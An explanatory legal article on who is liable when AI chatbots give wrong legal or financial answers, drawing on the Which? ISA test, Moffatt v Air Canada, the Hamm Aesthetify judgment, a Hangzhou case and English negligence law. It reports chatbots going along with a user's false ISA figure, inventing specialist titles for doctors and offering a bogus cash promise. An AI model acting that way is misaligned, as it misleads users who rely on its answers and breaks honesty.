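# Liability for AI-Generated Legal and Financial Advice Across Different Legal Systems

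## How a chatbot's wrong answer becomes a legal claim

Liability for AI-generated legal and financial advice concerns who bears the loss when someone acts on a chatbot's wrong answer about law or money. Few statutes address this directly, so courts and regulators mostly apply rules that predate chatbots, including those on contract, negligence, product liability, consumer protection, and the licensing of lawyers and financial advisers. The hardest cases involve general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions on any subject but are not sold as lawyers or financial advisers.

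A British savings question shows how such a loss can start. An ISA (individual savings account) shelters interest and investment gains from tax, and in 2025 a saver could pay in at most £20,000 a year. That September the consumer organisation Which? drew up 40 questions for six AI tools, including one with a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The results, reported in November 2025, showed that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice on investing the £25,000 without correcting the figure. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's fuller account of the tests for Which?, reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

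So the mistake began with the person asking. Some retellings omit this detail. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, for example, says the two chatbots told users they could invest £25,000. The difference matters legally because a human adviser who heard a client name the wrong limit and said nothing would look careless, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot company has any duty to correct its users' mistakes.

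### From answer to loss

To recover anything, a real saver who followed that answer would have to prove what the answer was, that it changed what they did, and that the change cost them money.

The parties may dispute even the wording of the answer, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day or with other settings. A claimant without a saved transcript is therefore at a disadvantage. When Which? ran a second test in 2026, with 15 personal finance questions, OpenAI replied that its own testing with web search switched on had produced different results.

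Companies defend themselves mainly by disputing reliance. The saver must usually show that trusting the answer was reasonable, and providers use disclaimers saying that output may be wrong or is not professional advice. In reply to the two tests, Google pointed to reminders inside Gemini to double-check information, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser". Anyone can also look up the ISA limit in a minute. The saver can point out that the answer sounded confident and gave no hint that anything needed checking.

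The claimant must also prove a loss, and the loss in the ISA example is smaller than it sounds. *How to manage ISA subscriptions*, the UK government's guidance for firms that run the accounts, requires each firm's systems to stop a customer from paying in more than the limit. A saver who took £25,000 to one firm would probably be refused and lose nothing. Splitting the money between two firms would get past the checks, but the same guidance makes savers with several firms responsible for staying under the limit. Under a companion guide, *How to close, void or repair an ISA*, the excess comes out of the account and loses its tax relief, and the income from it counts towards the saver's ordinary tax-free allowance for interest. If the extra £5,000 earned 4 per cent for a year, the interest would be £200. A saver who pays 20 per cent tax and has used up the allowance would owe £40 on it, too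 little to justify hiring a lawyer. A missed court deadline or a badly timed pension withdrawal can cost far more, but the claimant has to prove the same things.

For this last step, the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that it was of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, expects difficulties with both requirements. If no one knows why a system produced a particular output, a claimant may struggle to show that anything the company did in training or releasing it made the difference, and the company may argue that the output was unforeseeable. But the Commission also notes that in negligence only the type of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism. A provider that warns every user about wrong answers will struggle to argue that a wrong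 answer was unforeseeable. Even if the harm was foreseeable, however, a company that took all reasonable precautions has not been careless.

### Who might have to pay

Nobody can sue the chatbot, because an AI system has no legal personality. The claimant has to identify a person or company behind it, and there may be several. The developer builds the AI model. The provider offers a chatbot to the public under its own name; OpenAI is both developer and provider of ChatGPT. A deployer is a business that uses a chatbot, usually one built by somebody else, on its website or in its service. For example, a bank might use one to answer questions about savings accounts. The Law Commission adds firms that supply data and firms that adapt a model for a special use, and notes that all these parties may be in different countries.

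A professional who used the tool is often the easiest to sue. An accountant who copies a chatbot's answer into a letter has a contract with the client and must meet a recognised standard of skill. Whittaker, summarising a July 2026 statement on English law in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that a professional can be negligent by, for example, choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its output. A developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot is harder to sue, because it has had no dealings with the user and may not know that anyone is asking its model about tax.

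The user may still bear part of the loss. Many legal systems reduce a claimant's damages in proportion to the claimant's own carelessness, a rule that English lawyers call contributory negligence. The law firm Enyo Law, describing the same English statement, reports that a private user is less likely than a commercial one to face such a reduction. Users can also become defendants. *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice?* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of California, where a person accused of bringing a baseless lawsuit can defend themselves by showing that they told a lawyer all the facts and followed the lawyer's advice in good faith, a defence that is not available to someone who followed a chatbot.

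### Five routes to a remedy

People who sign up for a chatbot accept terms of use, which usually form a contract with the provider. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue under it. The user must show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult because providers write terms that promise little about accuracy. If the provider did break a promise, damages aim to put the user in the position they would have been in had the provider kept it, and the user can recover lost money as readily as the value of damaged property. The law firm Slaughter and May says that contracts will often settle who carries the risk, and that the question is harder when there is no contract.

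A claimant can sue in negligence without having a contract with the defendant. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing a particular person a particular kind of harm), fell short of it and so caused the loss. A branch of negligence called negligent misstatement, or negligent misrepresentation, covers careless false information or advice on which someone reasonably relies to their loss. Courts generally look for a sign that the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant for getting the answer right. Damages return the claimant to where they stood before relying on the answer, so the saver could recover the extra tax but not the growth the chatbot had forecast.

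The extent of a chatbot company's responsibility is debatable. A writer in the barristers' magazine Counsel suggests that a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may owe users the level of service they would get from a human secretary. The writer considers it too narrow to define the company's duties only by its contract and on-screen warnings. If that is right, a company's advertising can increase its duty to users even when its terms are written to limit that duty.

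Product liability is usually strict, meaning that the injured person must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Brown points out that a court hearing a claim over bad legal advice would then no longer need to decide whether software can practise law. It would look instead at the software's design, its warnings and whether its marketing invited people to rely on it. But legislators and judges built these regimes around physical goods, and the damages typically cover death, injury and damaged property. The European Union has now brought standalone software within its product liability directive and made defects easier to prove, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but covering software does not by itself make lost savings recoverable.

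Public bodies are the main enforcers of licensing rules. Most countries reserve some legal work for licensed lawyers, and doing that work without a licence is the unauthorised practice of law. Financial regulators similarly require authorisation for certain activities, which together make up the regulatory perimeter. The typical one is a personal recommendation, which is advice that presents a specific financial product as suitable for a particular person. The authority must show that someone did reserved work without permission, but usually not that anybody lost money. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) lists fines, jail and orders to stop among the American penalties for unauthorised legal practice.

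None of that compensates the user. A harmed person can sue under these rules only if a statute grants a private right of action. Brown notes that California grants none for unauthorized practice, although the insurer Nippon Life has based part of its Illinois lawsuit against OpenAI on such a claim. According to Escher and colleagues, nonlawyers are generally not liable for malpractice either, because without a lawyer–client relationship they have no duty to breach. An unlicensed adviser may therefore owe the victim less than a licensed lawyer would.

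Consumer protection law targets misleading and unfair business practices. A public authority usually enforces it, and some countries also let consumers or their associations sue. The main question is whether the company's claims or conduct would mislead an ordinary customer, often without proof of carelessness. The law is better suited to a case about advertising, such as a claim that a chatbot can replace a lawyer, than to a case about one wrong number in one conversation. Authorities can obtain penalties, orders to change the advertising and sometimes refunds.

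| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Usual result | Main obstacle when only money is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and terms of use | The user, against the company on the other side of the contract | A broken promise and a resulting loss | Damages | Terms that promise little and limit liability |
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Duty, carelessness, reasonable reliance on the words, foreseeable loss | Damages, less the claimant's own share | Showing that a duty covers this kind of loss |
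| Product liability | The injured person | A defect, damage and the link between them | Damages without proof of carelessness | Lost money alone usually falls outside |
| Licensing of professions | Regulators, bar authorities, prosecutors; private persons only where a statute allows it | Reserved work without a licence | Fines, orders to stop, criminal penalties | The user often receives nothing |
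| Consumer protection | Public authorities; in some countries consumers or their associations | A misleading or unfair practice | Orders, penalties, sometimes refunds or damages | Fits advertising better than a single answer |

### Why advice cases are hard

The saver's tax bill resulted from a chatbot's answer, and lawyers call this kind of harm pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a household robot breaks someone's leg, by contrast, the lost wages follow from an injury, and courts routinely award them. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, largely because careless words can reach any number of people and liability would have no obvious limit. The usual exception covers advice within a close relationship, such as that between an accountant and a client. Chatbots fit neither the general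 restriction nor the exception well, because a provider serves millions of strangers, as a newspaper does, but its system composes each answer for one person, often around that person's own facts.

The Law Commission illustrates AI negligence with a cleaning robot that injures an infant, a case of physical harm in which the discussion can go straight to foreseeability. When a chatbot's wrong answer causes only financial loss, the claimant must first establish that a duty of care exists. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty to economic injury from general-purpose models, but only where a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Overlooking an ISA limit would probably not qualify.

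A second difficulty is the line between information and advice. Broadly, anyone may explain what the rules are, but applying them to one person's situation can require a licence. "The ISA limit is £20,000" is information, while a plan for dividing one saver's money between particular accounts is closer to advice. Escher and colleagues illustrate the line with a worker who shouts "I resign" in an argument and asks whether that counts. A 2023 model's answer opened with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and could offer general information. GPT-5.5's answer in 2026 placed the worker in California and described how the employer would very likely treat the outburst.

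Their audit suggests that this shift is general. They took 65 American court cases about nonlawyers who had given legal help, rewrote each as a first-person request, and put the requests to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They classed 58.4 per cent of the 26,910 responses as work that the courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave such responses more often. Mentioning the user's location raised the rate in 21 of the 23 models. The figure does not describe everyday use, since the researchers wrote the requests to draw out this kind of help. A language model also did the labelling, and it agreed with the two human annotators less closely than the annotators agreed with each other. The trend is still hard to dismiss, and it matters legally because tailored answers bring a provider nearer to work that needs a licence and make a user's trust look more reasonable.

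The last problem is that most of these rules assume a human adviser. According to PYMNTS, financial regulation developed around a licensed person who owes the client a duty of care, carries insurance and answers to a regulator. Britain's financial regulator does not regulate AI-generated financial information, though 44 per cent of Britons believed that it did, according to City AM's *Use AI for investing at your own risk, warns watchdog*. Rules that depend on a person's state of mind are even harder to apply to AI. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and learns that false statements sell more. British law makes it a crime to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. Nobody at the company read the messages, so a prosecutor might be unable to prove knowledge or recklessness, whereas a human salesperson who did the same would have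 known what they were doing.

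## Air Canada and a German clinic: businesses held to what their chatbots said

A claim is easiest to bring when a chatbot on a business's own website gives wrong information about that business, because the user knows whose website it is and the business knows the right answer. In two such cases, one Canadian and one German, the company argued that it should not be held responsible for statements no employee had written. Both cases led to rulings.

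### A bereavement fare and a linked page

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, which became the main evidence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

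According to the chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee had said anything about applying afterwards. Moffatt bought tickets out for $794.98 and home for $845.38, applied for the refund on 17 November and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a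 refund.

### How the tribunal found negligence

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case without an oral hearing, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. Claims for pure economic loss often fail because no such duty exists, but Moffatt was about to buy a ticket from the company that supplied the information, which is close to the kind of relationship that the usual exception covers. Air Canada had already conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading.

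Air Canada argued mainly that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Taken literally, this would have freed the airline from responsibility for its human staff as well. Rivers paraphrased the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

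Rivers gave little reasoning on carelessness. Air Canada supplied no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with good testing records might do better, but the decision does not establish how much testing is enough. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their website chatbots tell people. That overstates the Canadian case, because Rivers still required carelessness and the airline barely contested that it had been careless.

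Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. The decision leaves open the effect of a disclaimer, because Rivers did not discuss any on-screen warning about errors. It also leaves open the effect of contract terms, because the airline relied on its tariff (its published conditions of carriage) but did not file the relevant text.

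Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. That left the sum. Air Canada offered no figure of its own for the reduced fare, so Rivers used $380 per flight, added the taxes and charges that a reduced ticket would also have carried, and awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (The ticket prices in the decision actually produce a difference of $670.88. Two ten-dollar slips in the addition cost Moffatt $20.)

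Negligence damages do not normally put claimants in the position they would have been in if a false statement had been true. Moffatt nevertheless ended up roughly where they would have been if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer, because the reduced fare existed and a customer who knew the rule could presumably have asked for it before flying. If a bank's chatbot invented a savings rate of 8 per cent, the customer would need a contract claim to get that rate.

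### A weak precedent

The tribunal handles small claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions do not bind the courts. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*, a judge may take a claim away from the tribunal if the issue is important enough for a court to decide it "to establish a precedent". No judge did this with Moffatt's claim.

A failed challenge to a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision also would not show that a higher court agreed with the tribunal's view of the law. The losing party can ask the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review, but this is not a re-hearing, as the law firm Pushor Mitchell points out in *I Want To Dispute A Civil Resolution Tribunal Decision*. In a 2025 appeal over car repairs, Justice Dickson of the province's Court of Appeal recounted that a customer had argued the tribunal's ruling was "patently unreasonable" and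 that the reviewing judge had rejected the argument. A decision can survive that test even if the reviewing judge would have decided the case differently.

Better precedents may be slow to arrive because the sums are small. In *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026), Bilanz describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of the mobile operator GoMo about roaming in France before his daughter's language course. It told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes. She used much less but got a bill for 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the bill only if she moved to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money after a consumer programme on Swiss public radio and television took up the case, which never went to court.

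### Specialist titles that the doctors did not hold

The German case comes from a much higher court, though its judgment is not final. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, sells beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered three questions about their qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and offered to book an appointment after each answer. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the second and third titles do not exist in Germany.

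A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then had it instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from answers. But it refused to pay €260 towards the cost of the letter or to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, never to repeat the statements. German courts usually treat the risk of repetition as continuing until the company signs such a promise, so fixing the chatbot did not end the dispute. The association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which hears this type of consumer claim at first instance, according to the law firm Härting.

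### Why the answers counted as the clinic's own conduct

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts likely to lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act defines a commercial act as a person's "conduct" in connection with selling goods or services. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot's answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided what it would tell people. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot and given it only the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false titles.

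On 12 May 2026 the court held that conduct includes the use of technical tools. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could steer how it answered. The repair counted against the company because an instruction and a word filter could stop the false answers, which showed that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot from the start. Aesthetify was still responsible despite using an outside developer, because the Act makes a business answerable for those it hires.

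The court accepted that nobody could trace why the model had produced these answers, but thought this irrelevant. It relied on a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the output of contract-generating software as the act of the company behind it. The judges admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since that software assembled clauses that people had written in advance. A language model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote, as the chatbot did when it gave the two doctors their titles. The comparison is probably the weakest point in the court's reasoning and an obvious target for an appeal.

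Aesthetify also argued that its liability should depend on whether it had been careless. Under German competition law, businesses that create a risk of infringements by others must take reasonable precautions. This applies, for example, to an online marketplace whose sellers may break the rules. The court refused to apply that standard because a chatbot is not a third party and the company had committed the infringement itself. Correct source material was therefore no defence. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient standard, since people considering cosmetic treatment will obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications and the filter was easy to install before launch.

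The judges left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Which? asked such a question about a £25,000 ISA allowance, so the Hamm judgment would not settle a similar case even if a British court chose to follow it.

Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The court rejected this because it believed that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The judges cited no survey, but they identified a difficulty for any business that promotes a chatbot as helpful and later calls it unreliable.

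### What the order requires

The order binds the company, although DLA Piper's title suggests that it binds the doctors personally. Aesthetify must stop describing its directors to consumers by any of the three titles, although it may use the surgical one if they complete the training. It must also pay the €260 with interest, and the costs of the case. The court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detain the managing directors for up to six months for each breach that is the company's fault. The association did not have to prove fault to get the injunction, but these penalties require it, so careful filtering may still protect Aesthetify from them if the chatbot uses the titles again.

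The Hamm court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question of attribution was new. The law firm CMS listed the judgment as not final in June 2026 in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper wrote the same month that the case "remains on appeal", but leave to appeal does not show that anyone has appealed. No Federal Court ruling or case number had appeared by early December 2026.

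### Money for one customer, an order for the public

Moffatt won compensation by proving that they had read the chatbot's answer, believed it and paid too much for tickets as a result. The Verbraucherzentrale only had to show that a false title could influence an average consumer's choice of clinic, which is much easier to prove than that a particular patient had believed the chatbot. The order it won protects future customers but doesn't compensate patients, so anyone who had paid for treatment because of the false title would need to bring a separate claim.

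The Hamm reasoning might help with part of that claim. In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result under Swiss unfair competition law and suggests that the principle may extend to contract and damages claims. This is plausible for the question of whose statement it was. But a claim for lost money also depends on whether the company owed the claimant a duty of care and on what the statement cost them, neither of which the Hamm court needed to decide.

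As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable American ruling. A California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants there no longer have to rebut Air Canada's argument, but they must still prove the rest of their case, and defendants may dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that the claimant was partly to blame.

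### A bank's chatbot and a law firm's chatbot

Suppose a bank's website chatbot tells a customer that she can close a fixed-term savings account early without a charge, and she loses £600 in interest by doing so. This is very close to Moffatt's case. The bank set the terms, she was already its customer, and she had no reason to think that another page on the site was more reliable than the chatbot. If a software company built the chatbot, the bank could try to recover its loss from that company, but on the Hamm reasoning it could not tell the customer to claim against the company instead.

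Her claim is weaker if the answer concerns something outside the bank's control, such as how the tax authority will treat her interest. The bank can argue that it does not make tax law and that official guidance was available, but she can respond that people expect a bank to understand how its own accounts are taxed. *Moffatt* is of little use here because Air Canada was the sole authority on its own fares.

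A law firm's chatbot might tell a visitor that she has three years to sue her employer when she has three months. If she waits, loses the claim and never hires the firm, she may not have the commercial relationship on which Rivers based the duty. She would have to argue that a law firm that invites legal questions on its website takes responsibility for the answers. That argument is respectable, but neither ruling decided it. If the chatbot instead called one of the firm's lawyers a certified tax specialist when he was not, a German consumer association could rely on the Hamm judgment almost word for word.

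*KI-Chatbots* (2026), a November article on a German financial news site, concludes from the Hamm case that insurance brokers and sales networks are also responsible for what their chatbots tell customers.

### A chatbot that speaks for no business

On attribution alone, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot looks more exposed to liability than Aesthetify. It usually has far more control over its chatbot than a clinic that bought one from a contractor, and it too chose to offer the chatbot to the public. Read literally, Rivers's statement that a company is responsible for all the information on its website would cover every answer ChatGPT gives on OpenAI's own site.

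The reasoning in the two rulings does not extend to general-purpose chatbots. Moffatt could trust the chatbot because it was describing Air Canada's fares on Air Canada's website, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about the ISA limit knows that OpenAI does not set it. An airline can also check its chatbot against a manageable set of policies, but a general-purpose chatbot may be asked about any tax rule in any country. A paying subscriber has a commercial relationship with the provider, so a duty of care is conceivable, but a court would have to explain it at much greater length than Rivers did. A court in Hangzhou, China, has declined to treat a general-purpose chatbot's promise to pay a user as a promise by its provider.

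A claimant using the German Act would have difficulty showing a link to selling. Aesthetify's chatbot praised the clinic's doctors and offered appointments, whereas a wrong answer about pensions does not advertise the provider in the same way. The claimant could argue that the Act also covers conduct connected with performing a contract, and that subscribers pay the provider to have their questions answered. The Hamm court did not have to consider this argument. Its judgment would apply much more directly if a general-purpose chatbot described itself as a licensed financial adviser, because the false statement would then concern the provider's own service.

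German courts have begun to attribute general-purpose AI answers to Google, but the claims came from the people the answers describe. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches* reports an interim order that the Regional Court of Aachen made on 24 September 2026. Google's AI Mode had linked a doctor to somebody else's criminal case for sexual coercion, and Google had refused to remove the statement. The court held that AI Mode produces new statements rather than just linking to other people's, and that Google is responsible for them. It followed a May 2026 Munich ruling against Google. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the Munich claim rested on a company's right not to have false facts spread about it.

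A user who loses money has no such right, because the false statement is about a tax rule or a deadline, not the user. The Aachen order also depended on Google's failure to act after the doctor complained about a specific statement. He could complain while the answer was still doing harm, whereas a saver usually discovers an error only when the tax bill arrives and a correction no longer helps.

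## A Chinese ruling and an English legal statement on when a provider is at fault

A user who loses money through a general-purpose chatbot usually has to show that the provider was careless, because the chatbot was not describing the provider's own fares or staff. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, has ruled on such a claim. No English court seems to have done so, but in July 2026 a taskforce chaired by a senior judge published its view of how English law would treat one. The ruling and the statement both start from fault, but the Chinese court went almost straight to what the company had done to prevent errors, while an English claimant must first show that the company owed her a duty.

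### A campus that did not exist

The fullest account of the Chinese case is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. A man surnamed Liang registered with the chatbot in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a college, and the answer included a campus that the college did not have. When Liang objected, the chatbot's replies repeated the error and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the answer was wrong. The replies acknowledged the mistake only after he supplied admissions information from the college's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

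Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. He claimed that the chatbot's answer had made him miss a chance to apply, and that he had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the company. The company replied that the chatbot's words were not a promise by the company, that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing. The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed.

Accounts of the case differ in places. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang was helping a sibling apply and that the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. In CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the law firm King & Wood Mallesons dates it to December 2025 and cites a court notice of 29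 December announcing that the judgment had taken effect. December is therefore the safer date. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so the details of its reasoning come from the court's notice and from reports like these.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make legally binding declarations, so the chatbot could not itself promise anything. The court then asked whether its words could count as the company's promise. It found that an AI system cannot be a company's agent, representative or messenger, and that this company had not used the model to set or pass on an offer. The company had also never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output, and nothing in ordinary business practice gave Liang good reason to trust a randomly generated offer of 100,000 yuan.

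Most of these reasons depend on the facts of the case. A retailer that set up its chatbot to offer refunds would be using the model to pass on its own offers, and a customer would have much better reason to believe them. The ruling is therefore of little help to a deployer in Air Canada's position.

### A service judged by fault

Liang might still have won compensation for the wrong answer itself. Article 1165 of China's Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause through their fault, while Chinese product liability does not require fault. The court applied Article 1165 because China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI treat the technology as a service.

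It gave four reasons for this choice. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed use that an inspector could test its quality against. Its answers are not normally dangerous in the sense that triggers strict liability under the Code. The provider cannot foresee or control those answers well enough. Strict liability might also hold back the industry. The points about fixed use and control are persuasive for a chatbot that answers questions on anything, but much less so for one sold only to answer pension questions, which its maker could test against a known set of rules.

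Fault mattered all the more because Liang was claiming pure economic loss, in the form of a lost opportunity and extra costs. If the company had injured him or damaged his property, that harm would itself have suggested a legal wrong. Without such harm, the company could be liable only if it had broken a duty of care.

### What the provider had to do

The court divided that duty into three parts. One is a strict duty for the provider to review its system's output for toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in 浙江法治报, calls this a duty of result, meaning that the provider is at fault as soon as such content appears.

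The provider must also warn users about the chatbot's limits. According to CTILS, it must tell them, where they will see it, that the content is AI-generated and may be wrong. For professional queries that touch personal or property safety, it must also give a conspicuous, explicit warning at a suitable time and place. This second duty is the part of the ruling most relevant to legal and financial questions, but the court did not have to apply it to Liang's query, which was about a campus.

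The provider must use the accuracy measures common in the industry and match the market's average reliability, but it does not have to guarantee a correct answer. Services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. CTILS does not include law or finance among its examples.

The company met all of these requirements. It displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. 浙江法治报 (2026) reported in April that the chat window notice told users the content was for reference only and that they should check it carefully. The company also used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents before composing an answer, and had completed the required government security filing.

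Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application, and the court found that the wrong answer had not materially affected his decision. The court therefore set out the provider's duty in a case with no proven loss. If a user had lost their pension savings, a court might require more than a one-line warning in the chat window.

Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, wrote afterwards that people should use chatbots to help with writing and searching, not to make decisions. The Hamm judges in the German clinic case started from the view that, in practice, people trust a computer's answer more than a human's. A short warning looks sufficient on Xiao's view but weak on the Hamm judges' view.

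### The English statement and its status

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led body that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. On 7 July 2026 the taskforce published the legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which six barristers drafted with the help of an expert group.

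The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. Whittaker, a member of the expert group, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The statement covers unintentional harm but not contract formation, so it does not address whether a chatbot's promise of money would bind its provider under English law.

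The drafters agree with the Hangzhou court that an AI system has no legal personality, and they therefore conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for one. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's, and a chatbot is not a person who can commit a wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, but an injured user of ChatGPT cannot hold OpenAI liable as if the chatbot were its employee.

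### Whose statement is it?

A claim for negligent misstatement normally needs a statement that a person or company made, authorised or adopted. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English decision settles whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. The taskforce expects courts to accept that it can where a business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, as in the Air Canada case. A business can also adopt an AI system's answer, for example by checking it and sending it to a customer under its own name.

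Providers of general-purpose chatbots face a much lower risk of liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a model or application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. A provider that clearly labels answers as AI-generated and says that it does not review them is also less likely to count as their author. Slaughter and May add that someone who merely passes on AI output, without any knowledge or belief about its content, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

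The comparison with passing on a message does not fit a provider well because, unlike a messenger, a provider helps shape the content by choosing the model, the instructions it receives and whether it can search the web. The taskforce partly allows for this by recognising that even a provider that is not the author of an answer may be making an implied claim about how it developed or tested the tool. A user could then sue over that claim instead of the false sentence about tax, but she would have to show that she relied on the claim.

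### From a bank reference to a chatbot

She would also need to show a duty of care. English law on careless advice goes back to *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts. The client's bank gave a favourable reference, free of charge and "without responsibility". The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges held that careless words can create liability for purely financial loss, even without a contract, if the speaker assumes responsibility for them and the listener reasonably relies on them. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had disclaimed responsibility when it gave the reference. Parliament has since limited the effect of such disclaimers, particularly against consumers.

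Later cases tied the duty to the purpose of the advice. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor bought shares after reading a company's audited accounts. The auditors owed it no duty because they had reported to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide what to buy. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), accountants wrongly told their client that it could use a favourable accounting method for certain financial contracts. They were liable for the cost of closing those contracts because the client had wanted the advice to help it decide whether it could safely hold them.

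The article in Counsel reads the 2021 decision as support for a duty on chatbot providers, but accepts that the scope of that duty is the difficult question. It argues that it would be odd if a human who gave detailed legal advice for a fee could reduce that scope to nothing with a general disclaimer. The comparison with a human adviser is strongest for a paid chatbot with a pension-planning feature. The provider of a free tool that answers any question looks more like the auditors in *Caparo*.

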